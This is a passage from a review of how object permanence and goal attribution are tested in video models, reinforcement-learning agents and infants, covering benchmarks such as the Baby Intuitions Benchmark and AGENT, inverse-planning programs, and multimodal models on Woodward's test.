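This conclusion does not follow because, by the formula, moving the representation along a probe's own weights always raises that probe's score, even if the probe was trained on random labels. Alam also reports that shifts in later layers had no effect, and takes this as evidence that the relevant information is in layer 5 and earlier. But Alam always measured the score at layer 5, which a change in a later layer cannot affect. To show that VideoMAE uses this direction, a researcher would have to measure something later in the network, such as whether the ball appears in the pixels that the network fills in. Alam leaves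 the pixel test for future work.

The weights of separate probes for the three groups of IntPhys videos pointed in largely different directions, which Alam interprets as separate representations of permanence, continuity and solidity. However, unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. Riochet and colleagues also made the second and third groups to test shape constancy and continuity, so the experiment didn't test solidity.

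### Asking a generator to continue the scene

A model that has to generate the rest of a video must use the information it has. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a test on this principle in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, with 150 kinds of rendered scene, 90 about permanence and 60 about solidity. Most clips last five seconds. The model receives the first half and a text description, then has to generate the second half, in which a screen moves away or a box opens.

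Some scenes are hard to solve by repeating what was last visible. In one, two marked boxes close over different objects and swap places before they open again, so a model has to show each object in its original box at the new position. In another, a turntable holding three identical cups, with a ball under the front one, makes half a turn. Seedance 2.5, a commercial generator, rotated the turntable correctly but then lifted the cup that was now at the front and showed the ball under it. It had left the ball at the front instead of moving it with its cup, much like Cosmos with its moving box. In a scene where three balls rolled into a tunnel, Gemini Omni Flash 1.1 produced a fourth ball.

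Such errors are easy to recognise, but the overall results are harder to interpret. Twenty people compared the continuations of two models at a time and chose the better one. They had to consider the match with the text, natural movement and object permanence all at once, so the result is not a measure of permanence alone. From 361 of these choices, Zhang and colleagues calculated ratings like those of chess players:

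| Model | How it uses the first half | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 Prime | remakes the event | 1,724 |
| MiniMax H3 | remakes the event | 1,724 |
| PWM-WROP | continues from the last frames | 1,680 |
| Seedance 2.5 | remakes the event | 1,650 |
| Runway Aleph 2 | repaints the same frames | 1,518 |
| Grok Imagine | continues from the last frames | 1,457 |

The ratings are relative, so even the top models may fail many of the scenes. Seven of the 14 models repaint the given frames and cannot show what happens afterwards, so their middling or low ratings may be unrelated to how they handle hidden objects.

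Zhang and colleagues made their own model, PWM-WROP, by training an existing generator, Cosmos3-Nano, on 1.5 million clips from the same 150 kinds of scene as the test. According to the ratings, people would prefer it to Grok Imagine in about 78% of comparisons. Across the six groups of scenes, it ranked first for motionless objects behind a moving screen and third for containers, but only eighth for collisions. The training probably helped, but the original Cosmos3-Nano was not among the 14 models, so the size of the improvement is unknown. PWM-WROP was also not tested on kinds of scene missing from its training, so, as with V-JEPA 2 and the boxes, its success could come from having learned how such clips usually end.

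A generator that produces a bad continuation may still have kept track of the object, because its internal states may contain information that doesn't appear in the picture. A model can also produce the right picture without tracking anything. If the text says "three balls", it can draw three balls at the end of the tunnel based on the text alone.

### Searching with hands and with simulated bodies

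Search tests instead require an agent to go to the hidden object. The agent often has to move away from where it last saw the object or lose sight of the hiding place on the way. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues have developed such tests, modelled on experiments with animals, in Animal-AI, a simulated arena in which an agent looks for food. In 2024, they reported that children did well both on tasks that required object permanence and on control tasks. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn from rewards by trial and error, had mixed results that did not show robust object permanence.

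An agent can fail a search for reasons unrelated to object permanence, such as poor steering around a wall. It can also succeed without object permanence, by exploring everywhere or by continuing to walk toward where it last saw the food. A good test therefore needs a control task in which the food stays visible, to check that the agent can reach it. It also needs hiding places that the agent would not reach by continuing in the same direction.

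A system may have information about a place without being able to use it to act well. Yin and colleagues trained small networks to choose a camera movement from a representation of the current view and a picture of the goal. Replacing the goal with a wrong one changed the direction of the chosen movement by 30 to 46 degrees, so the goal did influence the choice. But movements chosen with the right goal did not bring the camera reliably closer to it than movements chosen with a wrong one. Although the test used recorded video rather than a real search, it distinguishes sensitivity to a goal from the ability to reach it.

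Infants show a similar gap, since they pass looking tests months before they search for a hidden toy. If they failed to search only because they had trouble combining two actions, practice should help them succeed. In 1997, Yuko Munakata and three colleagues taught seven-month-olds the actions they needed to fetch a toy that was out of reach. The infants used these actions to get a toy they could see, but not one that was hidden. Munakata and her colleagues proposed that knowledge of hidden objects comes in degrees, so that a weak representation may be enough to make an infant look longer, while reaching requires a stronger one. In other tasks, the gap can persist past infancy. Bruce Hood, Susan Carey and Sandeep Prasada reported in 2000 that even two-year-olds failed to show knowledge of solidity and support when they had to predict where an object would end up.

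V-JEPA 2's results superficially resemble this pattern. ViT-H gets most IntPhys pairs right and retains a trace of a hidden ball, but the trace is too weak to bring its prediction closer to the world with the ball than to the one without it. The evidence doesn't support a deeper comparison, because the IntPhys score also improved after training that had little to do with permanence, and no one has shown that the trace causes the correct answers. Researchers could test for a closer parallel by using one network for both tests. They could measure its prediction error when a ball disappears, let it control an agent that has to fetch the ball, and check whether strengthening the trace improves the search.

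## Designing tests of what a system expects of agents

A tester can reveal a hidden ball by lifting a screen, but a viewer can only infer an agent's goal from its movements, which usually fit more than one goal. If a circle moves up and to the left eight times and touches a heart each time, it may want the heart, be heading for the upper-left corner, or just be repeating a movement. A test of goal attribution needs a scene in which these explanations lead to different predictions.

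Two groups turned the infant experiments on goals into machine tests at about the same time. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnić and colleagues, 2021) used flat shapes seen from above, while *AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) used three-dimensional animations.

### Eight trials and a test

The scenes in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark are grids of ten by ten squares. The agents are simple shapes without eyes or limbs, modelled on a 1944 animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, in which viewers see a large triangle chasing a smaller one and a circle. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials followed by one test trial. There are five task sets of 1,000 episodes, and each episode has two possible endings:

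| Task set | Familiarisation | Less surprising ending | More surprising ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | the agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in about the same place | it goes to that object in a new place | it goes to the other object, in the old place |
| Separate agents | the agent always goes to the same one of two objects, in varying places | a new agent goes to the other object | the old agent goes to the other object |
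| Inaccessible goals | as for separate agents | walls enclose the usual object, and the agent goes to the other one | the agent goes to the other object although it could reach the usual one |
| Efficiency | the agent goes around a wall to an object | the wall has gone or moved, and the agent takes the short way | the agent repeats its old detour |
| Instrumental actions | the agent uses a key to remove a barrier, then goes to the object | the barrier is not in the way, and the agent goes straight to the object | the agent fetches the key anyway |

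In the tests of separate agents and inaccessible goals, a viewer has no firm reason to expect or rule out the less surprising ending. A system only has to be less surprised by it than by the other ending.

Gandhi and colleagues measure a network's surprise by its largest prediction error in any frame of the test trial, because averaging over the trial consistently gave lower scores. They then calculate pairwise accuracy as in the tests with objects.

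### Object, place and path

Take a preference episode in which the agent is a grey circle that starts at the bottom of the grid. There is a blue heart in the upper left and a yellow cross in the upper right. In all eight familiarisation trials, the circle goes to the heart. For the test, the heart and the cross swap places. The two endings then differ from what the viewer has seen in opposite ways:

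| Ending | Object | Place | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circle goes right, to the heart (expected) | same | new | new |
| The circle goes left, to the cross (unexpected) | new | same | same |

On such pairs, a system scores 100% if it expects the circle to go to the heart and 0% if it expects the circle to go to the upper left, so a score near 0% is more informative than a score near 50%. A system that expects the circle to go to the nearer object should score about 50%, because Gandhi and colleagues balanced the distances so that the preferred object is not consistently closer or farther away.

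This design separates the object from the place and the path, but not the place from the path, so a system that scores zero may have learned either the place or the path. A tester could find out which by moving the circle's starting point, so that the circle would have to take a new path to the old place. In the tasks on separate agents and inaccessible goals, the objects change places throughout familiarisation, so only the goal object stays the same.

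A system can also pass the preference task without the idea of a goal. Every familiarisation trial ends with the circle beside the heart, and the unexpected ending is the first time the circle appears beside the cross. The system could be reacting to a new combination of shapes. Psychologists answered the same objection to Woodward's experiment by leaving out the second toy during habituation. None of the five task sets includes this control.

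### Shortcuts in the other tasks

The efficiency task has two versions of the unexpected ending. In one, the agent repeats the path it took when the wall was there. This path is longer than the direct one, and a longer video gives a network more frames in which to make a large error. In the other, the object starts closer to the agent, so the inefficient path takes the same time as the efficient one.

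A network could still pass both versions by learning that shapes on this grid take the shortest way to objects, without inferring anything about the particular agent it is shown. Gandhi and colleagues therefore included an agent that made the same detours during familiarisation with no wall in the way. They count a pair as correct if a later detour by this irrational agent is less surprising to the network than one by an agent that had been efficient. A network that does not use the familiarisation trials cannot do better than chance on these pairs.

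The inaccessible-goal task is easier to pass for the wrong reason. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, point out that a network may have learned only that agents go to objects and cannot pass through walls. When just one object is within reach, the network predicts that the agent will go there. When both are within reach, it divides its prediction between them, so its error is larger whichever one the agent chooses. The network therefore gets the pair right without learning which object the agent preferred.

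For instrumental actions, the shortcut is to predict that the agent always goes straight to the object. This works when there is no barrier or when the barrier doesn't block the object. In a third kind of pair, the agent fetches the key in both videos, but the barrier blocks the object in only one of them. The shortcut predicts the wrong movement in both videos, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. A network can therefore have a fairly high average score across the three kinds of pairs without having learned what the key is for.

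### Learning the parts separately

Networks can first train on 28,000 background episodes, all with expected endings. In these episodes, Gandhi and colleagues presented the parts of the later tests separately. In episodes that show preferences, both objects lie right next to the agent, so the network sees consistent choices but no journey to the chosen object. Other episodes show journeys to a single object. In the training episodes with a key, the barrier surrounds the agent, whereas in the test it surrounds the object.

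To pass, a network has to combine what it learned from different episodes, which makes success more convincing. Failure is harder to interpret, since a network may fail the preference test because it doesn't represent preferences or because the test's familiarisation trials are much longer than those it trained on. Infants get no background training, though they have watched people for months. Gandhi and colleagues describe the thousands of training episodes as a generous substitute for the short familiarisation that infants get in the laboratory.

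Testers can also use a version with objects and agents that did not appear in training, and a three-dimensional version of all the tasks except instrumental actions. Changing the shapes shows whether the result depends on familiar pictures, but the episodes keep the same structure, so a system could still use the same shortcuts.

### Walls, ramps and hidden obstacles in AGENT

AGENT has 8,400 videos of a sphere, cone or cube that rolls, climbs and jumps through scenes with walls, ramps, platforms and chasms. Shu and colleagues combined them into 3,360 trials, of which 960 form 480 test pairs. As in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, the training trials have only expected endings. There are four scenarios:

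| Scenario | Familiarisation | Surprising ending | Accuracy of one adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preference | the agent goes to one of two objects | it goes to the other | 95% |
| Action efficiency | the agent takes an efficient way past an obstacle | it takes an inefficient way, or passes through a wall | 91% |
| Unobserved constraints | the agent makes a detour that is partly behind a screen | the screen falls, and nothing behind it explains the detour | 92% |
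| Cost against reward | the agent overcomes some obstacles for each object and gives up at others | it chooses the object for which it had done less | 87% |

Each scenario has several types of trial, 13 across all scenarios, and most types prevent a system from relying on a particular shortcut. In the efficiency scenario, a system might learn to expect a jump whenever there is an obstacle, so one type leaves the obstacle in the scene but out of the agent's way. Another type has a door or a bridge. A system might also learn to expect whatever path is closest to a straight line, so in one type the surprising agent goes directly through the wall.

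The scenario with unobserved constraints tests whether a system can infer the cause of an action, much like the bouncing ball test in X-VoE. The agent jumps, lands behind a screen and reaches its object. If agents are efficient, there must have been something to jump over. A system could pass by treating an empty space behind the screen as surprising whatever the agent did, so in the second type of trial the falling screen always reveals an obstacle. In the surprising video, the obstacle is a low wall or a wall with a doorway, which would not have required such a jump.

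The cost-against-reward scenario is the most interesting in terms of design. It follows an experiment with ten-month-olds by Shari Liu and three colleagues in 2017. The agent crosses a medium obstacle to reach object A but gives up at the hardest one. It crosses an easy obstacle to reach object B but gives up at a medium one. If the agent acts only when an object is worth the effort, then

- cost of the medium obstacle < value of A < cost of the hardest obstacle
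- cost of the easy obstacle < value of B < cost of the medium obstacle

so A must be worth more than B. At the test, both objects appear together for the first time, and the agent should choose A. It has reached each object once and given up on each once, so counting earlier encounters does not help. This removes the explanation that was left open in the preference task with the heart and the cross, since neither object is new to the agent. But A has also always appeared with the larger obstacles, and a system might learn to pick the object that went with them.

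### Cues that remain in AGENT

Goal-preference trials in AGENT allow more shortcuts than the scenario's high human score might suggest. The objects change sides in only half of the test videos. In the other half they stay in their usual places, so a system that tracks only places gets these pairs right and the swapped ones wrong. Its average is 50%, the same as guessing, so only separate scores for the two halves would show what it had learned.

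In two of the four types of preference trial, the less preferred object is also behind a harder obstacle in the test. A system that expects agents to avoid hard obstacles can get all of these trials right without using the familiarisation video. Shu and colleagues found that one of their networks relied on this cue. The other two types, in which both objects are equally hard to reach, better measure whether a system has inferred a preference. One of the two trial types in the cost-against-reward scenario has the same problem.

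Shu and colleagues deal with shortcuts mainly by changing the training. They train a system on all but one type of trial within a scenario and test it on the missing type, or train it on three scenarios and test it on the fourth. In stricter versions, the system trains on only one type or one scenario. A shortcut such as avoiding the harder obstacle should fail on test trials where it does not apply.

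Each group has reservations about the other's benchmark, though both describe the two as complementary. Gandhi and colleagues consider the differences between AGENT's training and test trials relatively minor, while Shu and colleagues note that the mazes in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark demand only limited knowledge of physical obstacles. AGENT's results are also less precise for individual types. If its 480 test pairs are spread evenly over the 13 types, each type has about 37 pairs and a margin of error of 16 points around 50%, compared with three points for a task set of 1,000 pairs.

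### How adults rated the AGENT videos

The human scores come from 300 people recruited online, who rated how surprising the test videos were on a scale from 0 to 100. They rated 240 of the 960 test trials, with ten people rating each trial. When Shu and colleagues averaged the ratings, the surprising video was rated more surprising than the other video in every pair.

The accuracy of a single adult, 91% overall, was calculated by adjusting the ratings for how each person used the scale and then comparing individual ratings. No one saw both endings of a trial, so each comparison is between two people. This probably makes the figure somewhat too low, because two people may disagree about a video for reasons unrelated to the agent. The average of ten raters is a stricter standard, like the majority vote on IntPhys 2.

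### What eleven-month-olds expected

Stojnić and colleagues showed infants videos from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark over Zoom, choosing the clearest examples of each task. Parents closed their eyes during the session. When the agent reached an object, the video froze on its last frame for up to a minute while the infant looked.

In the main experiment, 58 infants with a mean age of 11.1 months took part in 288 sessions, and 32 of them completed all six tasks. The study counts the efficient and the inefficient agent as separate tasks. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if infants had no real preference for either ending:

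| Task | Infants | Looked longer at | *p* | Extra looking at the unexpected ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48 | the unexpected ending | 0.049 | – |
| Separate agents | 49 | neither reliably | 0.071 | – |
| Inaccessible goals | 47 | neither | 0.891 | – |
| Efficient agent | 47 | the unexpected ending | 0.008 | 2.6 s |
| Inefficient agent | 49 | neither reliably | 0.119 | 1.5 s |
| Instrumental actions | 48 | neither | 0.853 | 0.2 s |

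The published paper plots the average looking times but doesn't give the numbers. The differences in the last column come from an earlier manuscript with the same title, in which Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues report averages for subgroups of infants, which are combined here. Infants looked for an average of 7.8 seconds when the efficient agent took the short way and 10.4 seconds when it made a needless detour. This difference is close to the typical one in the infant literature.

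Infants showed an expectation in two of the six tasks, and across all six they did not look reliably longer at the unexpected ending. The preference result is only just significant, and would not be after a correction for six tests. But a smaller experiment with 26 infants, 24 per task, had already found both effects, with *p*-values of 0.040 and 0.016. The second *p*-value does not match the test statistic printed beside it, probably because the paper labels a *t* value as *F*. Finding the same effects in two samples is reasonable evidence that infants of this age expect an agent to keep going to the same object and to take an efficient path, even when the agent is a plain shape seen from above.

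### Why infants may have failed

In the task with separate agents, the infants tended to look longer at the ending designed to be expected, possibly because it was the only one with a new agent. An earlier experiment by Jennifer Buresh and Amanda Woodward had shown the new agent in both endings. In the inaccessible-goal task, the walls changed between familiarisation and test. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may have taken the new layout for a different place and not carried over what they knew about the agent.

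Some of the studies behind these tasks also used older infants. The study on accessible objects tested 16-month-olds, and the one on pulling a cloth to get a toy tested 12-month-olds. Those 12-month-olds were familiar with the cloth but not with the triangular key that dissolves a barrier.

The manuscript has some evidence that the instrumental task was too much for infants to take in. The 21 infants whose looking time fell by half during the eight familiarisation trials later looked longer when the agent fetched the unnecessary key (7.1 against 5.3 seconds). The other 27 looked longer when it went straight to the object (10.0 against 8.8 seconds). A preference for novelty is unlikely to explain why the 21 infants looked longer at the trip to the key, because they had already seen it eight times. However, the researchers thought of this comparison only after collecting the data, and the groups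 are small.

### Where "infant-level" applies

In the preference and efficient-agent tasks, a system that scores the expected ending as less surprising than the unexpected one matches the direction of infants' surprise. No accuracy counts as infant-level, though, because the looking times show only a group difference and don't measure how many pairs an infant would get right.

A system that scores 100% on the tasks about separate agents, inaccessible goals and instrumental actions succeeds where eleven-month-olds did not on these videos. A score of 50% would match the infants better. The tasks are still worth passing, but the standard comes from the designers' account of goal-directed action and from infants' success in other experiments.

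The test with the inefficient agent is harder to score, because it is unclear which answer should count as correct. Gandhi and colleagues count a system as correct if it is less surprised by the inefficient agent's later detours than by the efficient agent's. Infants' reactions to the two agents, however, did not differ reliably (*p* = 0.484). Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect even a previously inefficient agent to be efficient in a new setting. This goes beyond their data, since the infants' reaction to that agent was not reliable on its own, and failing to find a difference between two tasks does not show that they are equal. According to the manuscript, infants who saw the inefficient agent first looked longer at the later detours of both agents, while those who saw the efficient agent first looked longer only at the efficient agent's detours.

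Overall similarity to infants is also a poor target. When Stojnić and colleagues compared the average reactions of infants and networks across the six tasks, a hypothetical system with a surprise of zero for everything was closer to the infants than any of the three networks were.

### Affiliation and belief

Agents in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark do not interact, and nothing in the videos suggests that they can be wrong about where things are. The infants seem to have understood the walls as blocking movement but not sight. Moira Dillon and Brenden Lake, two members of the group behind that benchmark, later worked on one for expectations that are more social. Li, Yasuda, Dillon and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Infant-Cognition Inspired Machine Benchmark for Identifying Agency, Affiliation, Belief, and Intention* that earlier benchmarks do not fully cover the social reasoning people need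 to understand others.

The correct prediction depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the grey circle sees the heart go into the left of two boxes and then leaves, and the heart moves to the right box while the circle is away. When the circle returns, a viewer who takes its belief into account expects it to go to the left box. A system that passed the preference test by predicting that the agent goes to its object would be wrong here, while a system that only remembers places would be correct. A fair test therefore also needs episodes in which the circle watches the heart move and should go to the right box.

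## How systems do on goals, preferences and efficient action

The first networks tested on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark learned that agents take short paths, but not which object a particular agent wants. A program that infers an agent's goal from its movements got almost every pair right, but its designers had built in the assumption that agents have goals and pursue them efficiently.

### What the first networks learned

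Gandhi and colleagues trained three networks on 80% of the 28,000 background episodes and used the rest to check that the networks had learned the training tasks. One network predicts the next frame of the video, and the other two predict which of eight directions the agent will move in next. Each network compresses the familiarisation trials into a short description of the agent, a design inspired by ToMnet, which Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues published in 2018. Two of the three networks do this with a recurrent network (RNN), which processes a sequence step by step, and the third uses ordinary layers (MLP).

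The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent. The last column is for HBToM, a program based on inverse planning that Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*.

| Task | Moves, MLP | Moves, RNN | Video, RNN | HBToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Separate agents | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
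| Inaccessible goals | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency: agent repeats its old path | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 94.9 |
| Efficiency: both paths take equally long | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| Efficiency: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Key: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 98.8 |
| Key: barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 97.0 |
| Key: barrier blocks the object in one video | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

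On the preference task, the two recurrent networks scored close to 50%. In about 70% of trials they predicted that the agent would go to the nearer object, whichever object it had chosen before. The MLP network scored 26%, far below chance, so it did use the familiarisation trials, but mostly to predict that the agent would return to the place it had gone before.

All three had learned to predict consistent choices in the background episodes. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that the recurrent networks had trouble with the test's longer familiarisation trials.

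The networks scored higher on inaccessible goals, at 74% to 82%, but they can't have done so by learning which object the agent prefers, since they showed no sign of having learned this on the preference task. The scores are consistent with the shortcut of predicting that agents will go to any object within reach. The video network didn't follow even this shortcut reliably, as it often predicted that the agent would go to the object behind the walls.

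The networks were excellent at finding short paths. But the two recurrent ones showed about the same surprise at a detour whether or not the agent had made pointless detours before. They had learned a rule about agents in general and hardly adjusted it to each particular agent. The scores on the tasks with a key followed the same pattern. Accuracy was almost perfect when going straight to the object was always right, and lowest when the network had to judge whether fetching the key served a purpose.

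These failures may partly reflect too little training. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate by the psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. Gandhi and colleagues' networks trained on roughly 200,000 trials, counting nine per episode. But Jara-Ettinger calculated that an infant would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to learn as ToMnet did, so more data might improve the networks' performance without making them better models of infants.

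### A later network with a different design

*Neural Reasoning About Agents' Goals, Preferences, and Actions* (Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling, 2023) presents IRENE, a network that combines a graph neural network, which represents things and the relations between them, with a transformer that encodes the familiarisation trials. IRENE achieved the best results on three of the five task sets, with improvements of up to 48.9%. HBToM had already scored at least 96% on every set, so gains this large must be relative to earlier networks.

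Bortoletto and colleagues name three strengths: attaching a preference to a particular agent, handling barriers that block an object, and handling irrational agents. The first networks had scored 48–50%, 47–63% and 50–74% on the matching tests, respectively. Success on the agent-preference test is particularly informative because the new agent appears in the ending that should be less surprising, so a network that merely reacted to unfamiliar shapes would get those pairs wrong.

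Bortoletto and colleagues also examined how each background task affected performance, and concluded that IRENE can combine what it learns from several of them to solve unseen tasks. A change of design is therefore a plausible remedy for at least some of the early failures. The three strengths they name do not include the basic preference task.

### A learned shortcut that transfers

For AGENT, Shu and colleagues extended ToMnet with a graph of the agent, objects and obstacles. Their network, ToMnet-G, predicts the agent's path, and its surprise score is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. They compared it with BIPaCK, an inverse-planning program. Both received exact positions, sizes and colours from the simulator, so the scores below do not measure whether either can recognise the scene in a video.

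| Scenario | One adult | ToMnet-G: all types | ToMnet-G: type left out | ToMnet-G: scenario left out | BIPaCK: all types | BIPaCK: scenario left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal preference | 95% | 84% | 75% | 71% | 99% | 98% |
| Action efficiency | 91% | 98% | 66% | 65% | 97% | 95% |
| Unobserved constraints | 92% | 89% | 69% | 73% | 90% | 87% |
| Cost against reward | 87% | 89% | 48% | 75% | 95% | 92% |
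| Overall | 91% | 90% | 65% | 71% | 96% | 94% |

When trained on every type of trial, ToMnet-G matched a single adult overall. It averaged 84% on goal preference, but it scored 100% where avoiding the harder obstacle worked as a shortcut and only 57% and 67% on the two types of trial where both objects were equally hard to reach.

The same shortcut can make transfer look better than it is. ToMnet-G scored 75% on the cost-against-reward scenario without training on it, but this again combines 95% on trials with a harder obstacle in front of the less preferred object and 55% on trials without that cue. The network had carried over a tendency to avoid obstacles, and there is little evidence that it weighed costs against rewards.

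One ToMnet-G result closely resembles V-JEPA 2's failure with the platform and the gap. Shu and colleagues trained ToMnet-G on all but one type of efficiency trial, then tested it on the missing type. When the wall was gone and the surprising agent repeated its old detour, the network got 90% right. When the wall was still there and the surprising agent went straight through it, the network got 5% right. A preference for straight paths would produce both scores. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only a few dozen pairs per type, but 5% is much too low to be chance.

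### Working backwards from actions to goals

Inverse planning starts from a model of how an agent with a given goal would act, then infers which goal would make the observed actions efficient. HBToM estimates how likely each agent is to choose each object and how efficiently the agent moves.

Suppose that an agent chooses its preferred object 90% of the time, and that at first either of two objects, A and B, could equally well be the preferred one. Each choice of A is nine times as likely if the agent prefers A. After eight choices of A, the odds that it prefers A are therefore 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one. The viewer can expect A with a probability of almost exactly 0.9 on the next trial. If surprise is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, the possible test events give:

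| Situation | Surprise if the agent chooses A | Surprise if it chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Same agent, both objects within reach | −ln 0.9 = 0.11 | −ln 0.1 = 2.30 |
| New agent | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 |
| Same agent, A walled off | – | −ln 1 = 0 |

These numbers are enough to solve three of the task sets. In the preference task, B is more surprising than A (2.30 against 0.11). With separate agents, B is more surprising from the old agent than from the new one (2.30 against 0.69). With an inaccessible goal, B is surprising only if the agent could have reached A.

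HBToM starts with a range of possible preferences and narrows it as it observes choices, so the 90% does not have to be specified in advance. If every probability of choosing A is equally plausible at the start, the expected probability after *n* choices of A and none of B is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This gives 0.5 for an unknown agent, 0.67 after one choice and 0.9 after eight.

To recognise the goal from the movement, the program needs the cost of each path. Imagine the agent on a straight track with A to the left and B to the right, where every step costs 1. A step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the total, because the agent has to undo it. HBToM sets the probability of a move in proportion to

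exp(−*β* × total cost of reaching the goal after that move)

where *β* is the agent's efficiency. With *β* = 1, an agent heading for A steps left with probability 1/(1 + *e*⁻²) = 0.88 and right with probability 0.12. With *β* = 0 it moves at random, and with *β* = 3 it almost never takes a wrong step.

Say the viewer expects A with probability 0.9 and the agent, with *β* = 1, steps right. The probability that it is heading for B rises from 0.1 to

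0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.9 × 0.12) = 0.45

and a second step to the right raises it to 0.86. The program has inferred a change of goal before the agent arrives.

The same calculation applies to irrational agents. If an agent takes detours during familiarisation when nothing is in its way, the estimate of *β* falls, so a later detour is less surprising. A wrong step has a surprise of 2.1 if *β* is 1, and 6.0 if *β* is 3.

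Zhi-Xuan and colleagues score a test trial by how much the probabilities of the goals change, how much the estimate of efficiency changes, and how improbable the movement was. They convert each measure to a plausibility between 0 and 1 and multiply the three, so one serious violation is enough to make the trial implausible. They had not yet tested how well the program does with each measure alone.

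### What the designers supplied

HBToM's scores of 95% to 99.7% are evidence that a few assumptions about agents, plus eight trials, are enough for the judgements the benchmark tests. The scores do not show that a system can learn those assumptions from video, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied the positions of everything in the scene, the set of possible goals, the cost of each step, the rules for keys and locks, and a planner that finds efficient paths. A version that first converted three-dimensional scenes into such descriptions performed similarly, so exact input was probably not essential.

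Some of HBToM's assumptions fit the tasks very closely. It keeps separate preferences for each agent, as the task with separate agents requires. It also has a rule that removes unreachable objects from the list of possible goals and rescales the remaining probabilities, which is almost the answer to the inaccessible-goal task. The designers knew the benchmark when they wrote the program, so its scores are weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of goal they had not foreseen.

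Nor does the program reproduce infants' reactions, since it scored above 98% on three tasks in which eleven-month-olds showed no reliable expectation.

BIPaCK also contains a planner, along with a physics engine that simulates walls, ramps and jumps. It looks for the path with the greatest value after subtracting the effort:

value of the object reached − total force needed along the way

It estimates the values and the weights in the effort calculation from the training trials, then adjusts them to the agent in the familiarisation videos. Its accuracy hardly changed when Shu and colleagues left whole scenarios out of training, as expected for a program that doesn't have to learn planning or physics from the trials.

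Training does matter for how well BIPaCK judges effort. On trials with a lower wall than before, it sometimes predicted that the agent would walk around the wall instead of jumping over it, because it had misjudged the relative effort. Its accuracy on these trials fell from 85% with full training to 75% when the efficiency scenario was left out. Across the 13 types of trial, BIPaCK's accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with that of adults, compared with 0.06 for ToMnet-G.

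### Labelling what is alive and what it wants

Treger and Ullman built one or two infant concepts into a network and left it to learn what followed from them. In their version of Woodward's test, a picture of a person, an animal or an inanimate thing moves to one of two objects, and the objects then swap places. The network has to predict whether the actor goes left or right next. Animate actors go to the same object in its new place, while inanimate ones repeat their earlier path.

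Two networks that differed only in their input learned from 320 examples. The one whose input labelled each actor as animate or inanimate reached 100% accuracy on new target objects. The other had to learn the distinction itself and reached about 80%, which rose to 87% with four times as many examples.

The researchers then tested transfer, using sequences that first show how an actor behaves and then introduce new objects. They retrained both networks on each new condition, so the results measure how easily a network adapts. With entirely new actors, the labelled network was perfect after a few rounds of training and the unlabelled one reached 65%. With a flipped layout, the labelled network reached almost 100% and the unlabelled one 68%.

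The label explains much of this result, because the new actors are labeled too. A network that has learned to match "animate" with "same object" can predict what an unfamiliar dog will do from the label alone. In the experiment on goals, the labels gave the network even more information. They identified the object that the actor wanted, so the network only had to find it in the scene.

In a better test, both networks received extra frames showing whether the actor could move by itself. One network first used 320 labelled examples to learn to classify actors from those frames, and then learned the prediction task almost perfectly. The other learned everything at once and reached only 60%, rising to 85% with the largest training set. Splitting the problem this way evidently reduces the amount of data needed. But a researcher chose the split and labelled the examples, and infants have to find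 the distinction without that help.

### Multimodal models on Woodward's test

Treger and Ullman also showed similar scenes to eight multimodal models without special training. In 100 videos, an animate actor went to one of two objects, which then swapped places. In another 100, a swinging pendulum pushed an inanimate actor towards one of the objects. Each model received up to ten frames and chose between two pictures of what might happen next. For comparison, 200 adults each judged one video.

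| | Animate: same object | Inanimate: same place | Effect of the kind of actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 88% | 73 points |
| Adults | 75% | 81% | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 90% | 53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 58% | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 94% | 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 49% | −3 |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 60% | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 47% | −12 |

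The last column is calculated from the other two. It is the share of inanimate trials in which the viewer predicted the same place, minus the share of animate trials in which it did. A viewer that treats both kinds of actor alike scores about zero, with a margin of error of up to 14 points.

Treger and Ullman point out that the models could nearly always tell which actors were animate (98% on average), but most predicted their behaviour poorly. They conclude that the models fail to infer how actors will behave from whether they are animate. This fits the four models at the bottom of the table, but the other four did change their predictions depending on whether the actor was animate. Even Claude Opus 4.6, which usually predicted the old place, did so much less often for animate actors (63%) than for inanimate ones (94%).

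The reason they did so is less clear. Only the inanimate videos contain a pendulum, and a model could predict a repeated push without representing what animate actors want. These models were also trained on large amounts of text, which may include descriptions of Woodward's experiment.

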